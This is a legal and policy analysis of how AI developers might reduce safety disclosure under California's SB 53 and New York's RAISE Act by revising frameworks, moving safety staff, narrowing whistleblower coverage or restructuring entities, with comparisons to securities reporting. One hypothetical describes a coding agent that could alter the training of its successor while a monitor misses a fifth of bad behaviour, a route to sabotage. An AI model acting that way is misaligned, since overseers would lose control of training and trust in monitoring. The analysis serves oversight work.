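The Hugging Face attack led to further changes. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Much of the existing text dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaved as intended, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

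These revisions add requirements, so a company that rewrites its framework does not always promise less. After a serious incident, it has to reassure customers and regulators. But if the new requirements appear only in the Preparedness Framework or in announcements, California may be unable to penalise OpenAI for abandoning them.

### Would fixed requirements go out of date?

Developers need to revise their frameworks. OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that it had first outlined in 2023, and Anthropic changed its policy five times in the first seven months of 2026, faster than a legislature could work. *Trust but Verify*, a review of SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, supports combining flexibility with independent checks, and lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

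A law can let companies choose their own tests and still set the minimum contents of a framework, as the Code does with its rule on risk tiers. Each company chooses its own measure of hacking ability, but must always have a measurable tier above what its model has reached. When a model reaches the top tier, the company must add a higher one, so the rule does not go out of date.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how requiring developers to cover a subject can limit what they leave out. In April 2025 the company moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. But the Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's framework of May 2026 includes the subject. The coverage is thin. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better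 than testing before it. Even so, the AI Office now has a written admission that OpenAI's work on this risk is at an early stage, and can ask about its progress.

METR also expanded its example framework as the law changed. The August 2025 draft was based mainly on the EU's Code. After California passed SB 53, METR published a November draft that added a section on reporting the risks of internal use, along with a changelog to help readers follow amendments.

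Requiring measurable thresholds might lead companies to concentrate on abilities that are easy to score. Experts who spend a week trying to misuse a model may learn more than a benchmark can show, but their conclusion is a judgement rather than a number. OpenAI says in its framework that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but cannot establish that it has. The law could allow for this by requiring a company to publish the score and explain any conclusion that differs from what the score suggests.

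## Can a developer report less by moving safety work between teams?

A developer that weakens its safety framework has to publish the new version if the change is material, but it usually doesn't have to tell anyone when it moves its safety staff to other teams.

Two parts of SB 53 depend on how a developer arranges its safety work. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so what it must report depends on whether anyone makes an assessment. The law also gives special whistleblower protection only to employees who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. By reorganising, a developer can probably reduce both what it must report and how many employees have this protection, though the law limits this more for assessments than for whistleblowers.

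### What counts as "any assessment"

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, doesn't define "assessment" or require one to be formal or written by a particular team. A transparency report has to summarise only the assessments that a developer conducted under its framework, but the duty to inform the state has no such limit. Courts usually assume that a legislature means different things by different words, and the act requires them to construe it liberally. A memo that a research manager wrote on her own initiative about the dangers of an internal model should therefore count as an assessment.

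If nobody assesses the risk, the developer seems to owe nothing under this provision, because it has no assessment to summarise and the statute doesn't require it to say so. The Office of Emergency Services would receive nothing and could not tell whether the developer had not assessed the risk or had forgotten to file. Requiring a short statement that "we made no assessment this quarter" would fix this with little extra work.

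Informal notes are harder to classify. Suppose one product team writes that its coding agent can change the program that trains the company's next model, and another writes that its monitoring software misses a fifth of the bad behaviour in its tests. Together, the notes describe a way for a model to sabotage its successor. But neither team mentioned 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, so the company could argue that neither note assesses a catastrophic risk. A central safety team might have combined the two findings in one memo, which would clearly have counted as an assessment of catastrophic risk.

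Relying on this argument would be risky for the company. If a court decided the notes were assessments, the company could face a penalty for failing to send a summary. If it had also told the state it had made no assessments, it might have broken the rule on misleading statements.

A company might instead ask its lawyers to commission the work, and then claim attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients from disclosure. The final text of SB 53 doesn't mention privilege, although *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the bill, asked the legislature to preserve it for anonymous staff reports and summaries of them. The company couldn't rely on the bill's grounds for redaction either, because they apply to documents that a developer publishes and not to summaries that it sends to the state. But a court might hesitate to conclude that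 the legislature had overridden privilege without mentioning it.

Privilege generally protects what lawyers and clients tell each other, not the underlying facts. The company would have a good argument for withholding its lawyers' advice about liability, but a much weaker one for withholding test results, especially if engineers also used those results to decide who could use the model.

### Does the framework require an assessment?

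The strongest counterargument is that a large developer isn't free to skip the assessment. Its framework must describe how it approaches "assessing and managing" catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. A developer that makes no assessment has probably either broken its framework or published one that leaves out a required topic, and both are violations.

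On this reading, a company can't report less by dissolving a team, because the duty belongs to the company and someone else has to make the assessments. Having lawyers run the work to keep it hidden doesn't help much either. If the lawyers' study is the only assessment, the company must either treat it as the one its framework promised and summarise it, or admit that it never made the promised assessment.

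This is the better reading of the statute, but it closes only part of the gap, because the developer's framework also sets how often assessments happen and how thorough they are. A framework might require one "when a model's capabilities change significantly", and the developer could then have nothing to summarise for several quarters. OpenAI's framework, as the previous section described, applies its risk processes to internal models only "in some cases".

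Developers could also cite the legislature's own analysis of the bill, archived by CalMatters, which says the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. "Whether" suggests that a developer could comply by admitting that it doesn't assess a particular risk. A court should give more weight to the statute, which requires every framework to address risk assessment, but the analysis makes the outcome less certain.

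A precise framework makes reorganising harder. A company that has committed to having "the safety team" assess "every internal model each quarter" can't dissolve that team without giving the job to someone else and probably publishing an amendment. If the company has said only that "appropriate staff" will make assessments "as needed", it can move everyone and the framework will still be accurate.

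### Who is a covered employee?

When a company has made no assessment and nobody has been hurt yet, the state may depend on an employee to warn it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act doesn't require the company to report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act leaves this to "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

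Under the section of the Labor Code that SB 53 added, which FindLaw reproduces, covered employees have three advantages over their colleagues:

- **Reporting a lawful danger:** A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. She needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. She can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate, and the company may not retaliate.
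- **Notice:** The company must tell her about these rights.
- **An anonymous channel:** A large developer must let her report internally without giving her name. It has to update her every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any of them whom she accuses.

It is unclear how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI describes a wide reading and a narrow one. On the wide reading, anyone who works on information security arguably addresses the risk of a critical safety incident, because the whistleblower chapter counts a theft of model weights that causes loss of property as one. That could include a large share of a company's staff. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only those of its members who work on catastrophic risks. The Institute expects that a court may have to decide.

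The statute refers to what an employee is responsible for, not her job title or job description, but in practice a job description is the easiest evidence to find. Suppose two engineers run the same test on an internal model, and one's job description mentions "catastrophic misuse" while the other's mentions "product quality". If both find something alarming that breaks no law, the first can safely report it. The second has to hope that a court will look at her actual work, and she'll find out only after she has risked her job.

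Whether employees know they are covered depends partly on how the company gives notice. It may send each covered employee a written notice every year and have her acknowledge it. To do that, it has to decide who is covered, and it could hardly deny later that an employee who received the notice was covered. Alternatively, it may put up a poster at work, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. The poster describes the rights of covered employees but doesn't tell an employee whether she is covered.

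SB 53 also doesn't specify what happens when a covered employee changes roles. If she discovers a danger in March, moves to a product team in April and reports the danger in May, the company could argue that she was no longer covered by then. The act doesn't require the company to warn her that she is losing this protection.

A company takes a bigger risk if it moves an employee after she makes a report. Once she shows that her report contributed to the transfer and that the transfer was retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have moved her anyway. A reorganisation planned before her report would be good evidence of this, unlike one announced the week after.

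### How the legislature narrowed the definition

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The legislature replaced this provision between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The California Report had recommended that protection extend to contractors and third parties.

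Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared that protecting too many people could harm their trade secrets and reputations. Senator Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

*More on SB 53* objects instead that the act is a "layoff shield". A covered employee who expects to lose her job could file a whistleblower claim and ask for a court order that freezes the decision. An appeal by the company would not suspend the order. This gives employers a reason to keep the number of covered employees small. *More on SB 53* exaggerates in saying that she would need "hardly any evidence". She has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules, and the act lets the company dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

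SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger before anyone is hurt. A table in the San Francisco Public Press article overstates the gap in SB 53 by classing reports made before harm occurs as "not protected". The main difficulty is that the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion is too hard to prove and will discourage employees with reasonable concerns.

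The definition could have covered people regardless of their role. The San Francisco Public Press reports that New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which protects employees at AI companies who reasonably believe they have found a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The newspaper also compared federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, and found that they cover any employee or contractor. Under laws like these, a company can't remove someone's protection by changing their job description.

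### Every employee can report a violation

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects employees in any role who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly leaves it in place. Kodama and Chen explain that an employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

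This matters more now that SB 53 has created new duties. Someone who isn't a covered employee, such as a product designer or an accountant, could report that the company had concealed a critical safety incident, ignored its framework, misled the public about a catastrophic risk or failed to send the state a summary of an assessment. So if a company moved its safety staff to keep an existing assessment from the state, anyone who knew could report it.

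The general law does not protect employees who report dangers that are legal. If an internal model could help an employee build a weapon, but the company had followed its framework and hurt nobody, there might be no violation to report. A company can therefore reduce protection for all its employees by making its framework vaguer, without changing anyone's job description.

Business groups that opposed SB 53, including the California Chamber of Commerce, thought existing law was enough. In a letter quoted in CalMatters' copy of the analysis, they cited a separate section of the Labor Code that protects reports of unsafe working conditions. That section would rarely cover reports about a model that endangers the public but not the staff. Luskin has a better argument that existing protection is wider: California courts already let employees sue if a dismissal violates public policy. But an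 employee can't easily predict whether a court will apply that doctrine to a danger that breaks no law.

It is also unclear who may use the anonymous channel. The Institute for Law & AI thinks any employee who used it to report a violation would probably have legal protection, because the people who run it have authority to investigate. But SB 53 only requires the company to open it to covered employees. If a company has five covered employees and one reports something, managers may easily guess who it was, and the act doesn't forbid them from trying to find out.

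Neither law clearly protects contractors. The legislature removed them from SB 53 in its last amendments, although the Institute notes that AI companies often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is an employee. Both protections also belong to California employment law, so a safety team in London would probably have no rights under SB 53, though it might have some under British law.

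### One developer, three arrangements

A hypothetical large developer has 40 people working on catastrophic risk. One of them finds that an internal model without the usual filters gives expert help with making a nerve agent, and that 200 employees can use it while nobody checks what they ask. There has been no incident. In its framework, the developer promises only that managers will "consider" who should have access, and they have done so.

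The company could organise the 40 people in three ways. It could put them in a central team that writes an assessment every quarter. It could place five in each of eight product teams, with job descriptions that mention only quality, and let each team keep its own notes. Or it could keep ten employees to supervise 30 contractors, who test the models and deliver written reports.

| | Central safety team | Staff spread across product teams | Mostly contractors |
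| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the finding is | In the quarterly assessment | In one team's notes | In a report to the company |
| Does the company owe the state a summary? | Yes | Probably, but it could argue that the notes are not an assessment | Yes, because the statute doesn't limit who makes the assessment |
| Who can report the danger with SB 53's protection? | All 40 | Uncertain for all 40, and depends on their actual duties | The 10 employees |
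| Who must receive notice of these rights? | All 40 | Those who count as covered, which the company decides first | The 10 employees |
| Who is entitled to the anonymous channel? | All 40 | The same uncertain group | The 10 employees |
| Who can report a violation of SB 53 under the general law? | Every employee | Every employee | Every employee, but not the contractors |

Spreading the staff out weakens both duties. The finding about the nerve agent would be hard to describe as anything but an assessment of catastrophic risk, so the company should still summarise it. But someone first has to notice it among the notes of eight teams and send it to whoever prepares the summary. The person who found it can't be sure she is allowed to go to the Attorney General.

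Contractors affect the two duties differently. A paid tester normally has to deliver a report, and a dated, titled report is harder to overlook than a note. But the tester, who knows the most about the danger, also has the least protection. If the ten supervisors ignore her report, she can lose her contract for taking it to the state.

Spreading staff across teams reduces disclosure if the company doesn't assign responsibility for the safety work, but can increase it if the company does. If the company wrote "responsible for managing catastrophic risk" into the job descriptions of all 40 staff and their eight managers, it would have 48 covered employees instead of 40. If it also appointed one person to collect their notes every quarter, the state might learn more than it would have from a remote central team.

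### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has broken up or rearranged several teams concerned with safety or its mission. The best-known case is from May 2024, before SB 53 existed, when the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned. The team worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company then said it had moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division so that they would not be isolated. Jan Leike, one of the leaders who resigned, accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

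In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and gave its seven members other jobs, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. That work is quite different from assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the team's members may never have been covered employees in that role.

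OpenAI's Preparedness team is the most relevant case because it assessed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Its responsibilities had gone to senior staff in existing teams, with different people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked staff to cut back on "side quests".

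OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat. The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report and that the two sides don't dispute how the work is now divided. They disagree mainly about whether to call the result a team.

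TNW fairly describes the case for dividing the work. Warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers may have more influence on what the company builds. OpenAI slowed down its next model in August, after the reported change, because of the model's cyber capabilities, so somebody still had the authority to intervene. The case against dividing the work is that there may be no single team that sees how the risks combine, as with the coding agent and the faulty monitor.

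None of these changes is known to have altered a legal duty. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team before SB 53 imposed any duties. After the Preparedness change, OpenAI still had to follow its framework and summarise any assessment of internal use. The leaders it described to the press would almost certainly count as covered employees, given their jobs. Less senior staff may have gained or lost that status, but outsiders can't tell, because companies don't publish job descriptions for existing staff or lists of who is covered. All the cases come from one company, so they can't show how common such changes are.

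### The EU asks who is responsible

Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define responsibility for severe risks at all levels of the company. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the safety framework has to outline these responsibilities. A signatory may still dissolve a central team, but it has to reassign the team's responsibilities, and the AI Office can compare the new arrangement with the framework.

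Measures 8.2 and 8.3 would help where safety staff are spread across product teams. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must give risk management staff enough resources, keep them independent and reward them for estimating risks correctly. Tying a safety engineer's bonus to her product's launch date would fit poorly with these conditions. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its internal governance, so the same bonus would be legal in California unless the developer's framework ruled it out.

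The Code's promise not to retaliate is also broader, covering "any person" who acquires information about severe risks through work for the company and gives it to the authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it. That should include contractors. Signatories must inform all their workers about their whistleblower policy every year, so nobody first has to work out which workers are covered.

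The AI Office can enforce a promise made in the Code, but a dismissed contractor probably can't sue over one, so these commitments are weaker in that respect than a covered employee's legal rights. Kodama and Chen note that employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had separate, enforceable protection since August 2026. A company can also give someone responsibility on paper without giving them any power.

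### How similar is this to segment reporting?

Whether someone is a covered employee depends on their work rather than their title, as it does for the chief operating decision maker in accounting. A company can therefore change who qualifies under either rule by reassigning work. An outsider who doubts the company's account needs other evidence. When SEC staff questioned Alphabet about YouTube, they asked about budgets, pay and board papers. A California court could ask similar questions about an engineer on a product team, such as whether a release needed her approval and whether her manager judged her on the risks she found.

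The "any assessment" duty resembles the accounting rule that a business segment exists only if the decision maker regularly reviews its results. Under that rule, a company can keep a figure out of its accounts by not sending it to the chief executive. A developer could perhaps likewise omit a danger from its summary by not asking anyone to assess it.

But every listed company has a chief operating decision maker, because somebody has to allocate its money, whereas SB 53 doesn't require a developer to have any particular number of covered employees. The framework has to explain how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, so the developer will need at least a few people to handle them, but it could manage with far fewer than 40.

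A chief executive also needs to know which divisions make money, so keeping the figures from her makes the company harder to run. But a developer can sell a model for months without knowing whether an internal version would help someone make a nerve agent, and that ignorance might not hurt the developer until after a disaster.

Finally, a company's accounts have to add up. When the medical equipment company merged home tests into laboratory instruments, the $30 million loss still reduced its total profit, and an investor could see that laboratory instruments had become less profitable. By contrast, if a developer stops assessing one of its internal models, no other figure in its summary has to change.

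## Can a developer leave the rules by changing its corporate structure?

A developer that rewrites its framework or moves its safety staff changes what it reports, but the law still covers it. It might escape the heavier duties altogether by changing its legal entities. This option is mostly unavailable to the biggest developers, which have trained frontier models themselves and earn far more than $500 million a year. A research company that earns little and depends on a rich partner has a better chance of avoiding those duties.

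### Who has trained a frontier model?

SB 53 covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The definition has no end date, so a company that has trained one such model seems to remain a frontier developer even if it never trains another. New York's version does not cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, according to DWT.

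The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the company is a frontier developer, whatever it calls the later stage.

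The result is less certain if two companies share the work. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. If one company did the original run and an unrelated one did the reinforcement learning, the model would cross the threshold but neither company would have done so alone. New York's law partly addresses this, because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that planned the split together could therefore count as one developer. That would be harder to argue if the second company had downloaded a finished model and improved it.

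Earlier bills dealt with such cases directly. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 1047 at one stage covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, New York's original text covered "knowledge distillation", in which a company uses a frontier model or its output to train a smaller model with similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final Act has no such clause. A separate company that only distilled and sold smaller models might therefore never become a frontier developer, however capable its models were.

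### A research company with a rich partner

A hypothetical research company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Last year it earned $40 million and spent $3 billion. Nearly all the money it spent came from a technology group with revenue of $80 billion. The research company is a frontier developer in every case below, but whether it is a large frontier developer depends on its relationship with the group.

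| Arrangement | Revenue that counts | Is the research company "large"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The group owns all of it | $80.04 billion | Yes |
| The group owns 60% of the votes | $80.04 billion, because the law counts all of an affiliate's revenue | Yes |
| The group owns 30% and has no other power over it | $40 million | Probably not |
| The group owns 30%, provides most of its money and must approve its budget | Depends on whether this is control | Uncertain |
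| The group owns nothing, but pays it to train the model | $40 million, unless the contract gives the group control | Probably not |

If the research company isn't large, it escapes the safety framework, the internal-use summaries and the civil penalties.

The contract may make the group itself a frontier developer. If the group decided what to train and supplied the data centres, the state could argue that the group initiated the training and used the computing power. That argument would be weaker if the group only ordered and paid for a model.

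The EU's AI Act deals with this case better. It defines the "provider" of a model to include a company that has someone else develop the model and then places it on the market under its own name. The Act has no revenue test, so a low-revenue research company that sold the model itself would have the full duties.

The choice of provider could still affect the maximum fine. For the research company alone, 3% of turnover is $1.2 million, so the alternative maximum of €15 million would apply. If the Commission could count the group's turnover, the maximum would be $2.4 billion. Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover, and it is open to dispute whether that includes a parent company's turnover.

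### When does a stake amount to control?

New York defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries, but it doesn't define control. Commercial contracts usually define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, "by contract, or otherwise" (Law Insider, *Affiliate of developer definition*), and a court might adopt that wording. On that definition, a 30% owner that chose which models to train would probably be an affiliate. An owner that could only block the budget would have a stronger argument that it isn't one, because it could stop decisions but not make them.

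Legislatures can instead define affiliates by a numerical threshold. A Nevada law on time-share property, in LegalFix's *NRS 119A.030* (2019), treats anyone with more than 20% of a developer's votes or capital as its affiliate. That test would cover the technology group with its 30% stake, but the group could avoid it by selling shares until it held 19%.

Accountants face the same question when they decide which companies belong in a group's accounts. A parent company "consolidates" the companies it controls, adding their revenue, assets and debts to its own. Control normally means more than half of the votes. An investor whose minority stake gives it significant influence usually reports only the value of the stake and its share of the other company's profit, so the other company's debts don't appear in its accounts.

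Enron, an American energy company, used this boundary to keep debt off its balance sheet by setting up special entities and leaving them out of its accounts. Under the accounting practice of the time, it could leave out an entity if independent investors controlled it and had put in at least 3% of its capital. In November 2001 Enron admitted that some of its entities had not met even this test, and it restated its accounts back to 1997. It filed for bankruptcy the next month.

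FASB responded in 2003 with a rule for entities whose outside owners had too little money at risk or too little power. Whoever bore most of such an entity's expected losses, or stood to receive most of its expected gains, had to consolidate it even without holding any votes. Since FASB changed the test in 2009, a company consolidates such an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. Congress had separately told the SEC in 2002 to make companies disclose material off-balance-sheet arrangements, so that investors could learn about entities that stayed outside the accounts.

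If the technology group chose which models to train and funded nearly all the work, it might well have to consolidate the research company under the current accounting rule, despite owning only 30%. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could produce the same result, but only if a court reads "control" broadly. Neither law requires a developer or its investors to disclose that they decided they were not affiliates. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record their computing assumptions and their affiliates' revenue in a memo. The memo would help an investigator, but companies don't have to file it.

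### Licences, spin-outs and sister companies

Licensing a model usually requires a transparency report, because it counts as deployment. But the text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate makes an exception for access given mainly for development. If the research company handed over an unfinished model for the group to complete, it would not have to produce a report at that point. The group would have to produce one at release only if it counted as a developer, perhaps because the two had acted in concert.

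"Third party" is also undefined. If the research company were a subsidiary and the group's engineers used its unreleased model, the company could call this internal use, which requires only a confidential summary. If it treated its parent as a third party, it would have to publish a report. It should not be able to claim that the engineers' use was neither internal nor by a third party.

After a spin-out, it is unclear whether the company's former affiliates still count towards its revenue. Suppose the group owned the whole research company in 2026 and sold it on 31 December. In 2027 the company is large if it "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. If this means its current affiliates, the company stops being large on the day of the sale. If it means the affiliates it had in 2026, the company stays large for another year. The first reading seems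 more natural. It favours the company here but works against a start-up that a large group has just bought.

It also matters which legal entity trained the model. If the group trained it and then moved the staff and model weights into a new company, the new company could argue that it had not trained anything and was only selling someone else's model, at least until it began a training run of its own. A court might reject this argument and treat the new company as the old developer's successor. If the group instead sold the subsidiary that had trained the model, that subsidiary could not make the argument.

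The first version of New York's RAISE Act exempted academic research, but not if the university later assigned the work to someone else, such as a spin-out company, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final exemption for accredited universities in the state has no such condition. The difference should rarely matter, since few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

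A group could also put its safety staff in a separate company. SB 53 bans retaliation by a "frontier developer", according to the digest reproduced by CalMatters, so a sister company that had never trained a model could argue that the ban did not apply to it. A court might disregard the arrangement if the developer gave the staff their daily instructions, but an employee would have to decide whether to report a danger without knowing whether the ban protected them.

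Moving its headquarters does little to free a developer from the rules. The RAISE Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a developer based in Texas would have to keep its model out of New York entirely to avoid the Act.

### Mergers and minority stakes in practice

These arrangements are hypothetical, and no frontier developer is known to have changed its legal structure to avoid safety disclosure. However, some real deals are hard to classify under the definitions.

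SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026. The deal made the two companies affiliates, though they may already have been, because New York's definition of a "person" includes individuals and Musk controlled both companies before the merger. SpaceX's revenue is in the billions, so the merger can only have moved xAI further above the $500 million threshold.

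The merger's effect also depends on its legal form. If xAI remains a separate subsidiary, it is still the company that trained its models. If SpaceX absorbed it completely, SpaceX should inherit its duties along with its other obligations, although the state laws don't explicitly address succession.

Minority stakes are common in the industry. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Whether these investors control the developers doesn't affect whether OpenAI and Anthropic meet SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, because each company's own revenue is far above it. The question will matter for a newer laboratory that raises billions while it has little revenue of its own.

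### What New York asks about owners

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state can act against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson did not say how it would.

New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held developer to name its current owners of 5% or more and anyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. An investor that sold its shares shortly before the filing would therefore still appear. The developer must also list every name it does business under. If it moved a model into a new subsidiary, it should have to file again, because the model would have a new owner. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

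This would tell officials about a 30% owner, but only large developers have to file. The research company in the example would stay off the register because it had decided that its rich investor was not an affiliate. The Act also doesn't expressly require a developer to disclose its stakes in other laboratories, or contracts under which others train models for it. The office could add these requirements, because it decides what the statement must contain. To find companies that wrongly consider themselves small, it would need to ask every frontier developer about its investors and affiliates.

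### Private companies and share offerings

For listed companies, securities law partly makes up for New York's looser ownership rule by requiring investors to publicly report stakes above 5%.

The companies that must file regular securities reports are mainly those that have listed their shares or sold them to the public. A private company must also file them if it has more than $10 million in assets and either at least 2,000 shareholders of record or at least 500 who are not wealthy or expert enough to count as accredited investors. Employees who received their shares as pay generally don't count towards these thresholds, and a fund can count as one holder. A company can therefore raise billions and remain private. Laws against securities fraud still apply to it, but they don't require it to publish annual accounts or report material events.

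OpenAI has reportedly been preparing to sell shares to the public, but that doesn't mean it has filed publicly. The SEC lets a company submit a draft registration statement confidentially and publish it as little as 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Press reports of a planned offering therefore don't show how far OpenAI or Anthropic has got in the process.

A developer that stays private avoids most securities disclosure but still has all its duties under SB 53, which applies to both private and listed companies. If it went public, it would also have to disclose material risks to investors.

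### Should research spending decide who is covered?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, proposes a test that depends less on particular models. The law would cover companies that spend heavily on AI research. The paper's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research company spends $3 billion, so it would be covered whoever owned it and however little it earned.

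Their main objection to computing thresholds is that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used too little computing power to fall under SB 1047. Models like o1 also perform better when they have more time to work on an answer, which uses computing power after training.

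It is also hard to decide what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing it used to generate artificial training data, or count a run twice if it failed and had to restart. A company just below the threshold would have a reason to choose whichever answers kept it there. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't favour using dangerous capabilities as the trigger either, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

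A law based on the company could require it to report regularly on new capabilities in any of its systems, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model became a new one. The law could also cover changes that involve no model, such as a developer quietly abolishing an internal safety check.

The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the research among several companies, such as four subsidiaries that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, including the common control tests in banking, and that evasion would be conspicuous because so few companies work at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for four subsidiaries with the same owner, but less so for separate companies linked by minority stakes and contracts, where there would again be a dispute over who controls whom. Their sample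 wording doesn't mention affiliates, though a legislature could easily add California's rule.

Spending is also open to interpretation. A company might classify some of its research as product engineering, and private companies don't publish figures that outsiders could compare. The sample text would add to the problem because it covers work aimed at abilities comparable to human cognition, and a company could deny that its work has that aim.

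Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that a spending test would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. If many developers could cheaply build a system that helped people make biological weapons, regulating the biggest spenders would not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer, but argue that the most advanced developers would still pose distinctive risks.

They also consider combining the tests, and say that a law triggered by computing power but imposing company-wide duties might be a "sensible, intermediate step". SB 53 comes close to this, but it identifies large developers by revenue. If it also treated a frontier developer as large when its research spending was high enough, the research company would have to publish a framework even if no one had proved who controlled it.

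## Which safeguards in financial reporting limit avoidance, and would they work for AI?

Under both SB 53 and the segment rule, a fact may go unreported because it never reached the right person. Securities law counters this with internal procedures, executives' signatures, audits and questions from a regulator. Congress and the SEC wrote these safeguards for investors in listed companies, so a legislature would have to copy them into an AI law before they covered safety reports.

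### Disclosure controls

Disclosure controls are the procedures that carry reportable information to the managers who decide what a company discloses. Rule 13a-15 under the Securities Exchange Act (eCFR, *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*) requires listed companies to have these controls and management to evaluate them every quarter.

In May 2019 a journalist told First American, which handles the paperwork for property sales, that a flaw in its software had exposed more than 800 million images of documents, some showing social security numbers. The company issued a press statement that evening and filed a notice with the SEC four days later. The SEC (2021) found that the executives responsible for both did not know that the company's security staff had discovered the flaw several months earlier and had not fixed it in line with company policy. First American paid $487,616 without admitting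 or denying the findings.

The SEC did not have to prove that anyone had lied, because the lack of a proper channel to the executives was itself the violation. It went further in 2023 in a case against Activision Blizzard, a video game publisher. The SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023) describes a company that knew its business depended heavily on attracting and keeping staff, but had no procedures for collecting and analysing complaints of workplace misconduct across its separate business units. Its management therefore couldn't tell whether there was anything to disclose. The $35 million is a poor guide to the penalty for weak controls alone, since it also settled a charge that the company had required former employees to tell it if SEC staff contacted them.

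Activision is the more useful precedent for AI because the information was scattered. If a developer's eight product teams each kept their own notes on a dangerous model and nobody read them together, a state with a similar rule could act without first proving that the notes were an "assessment". The rule would also help with incident deadlines. If an engineer's ticket about a falsified log sat unread for a month, the company could be liable for having no procedure to get it to the safety team, even if a court found that the 15-day reporting period had not yet started.

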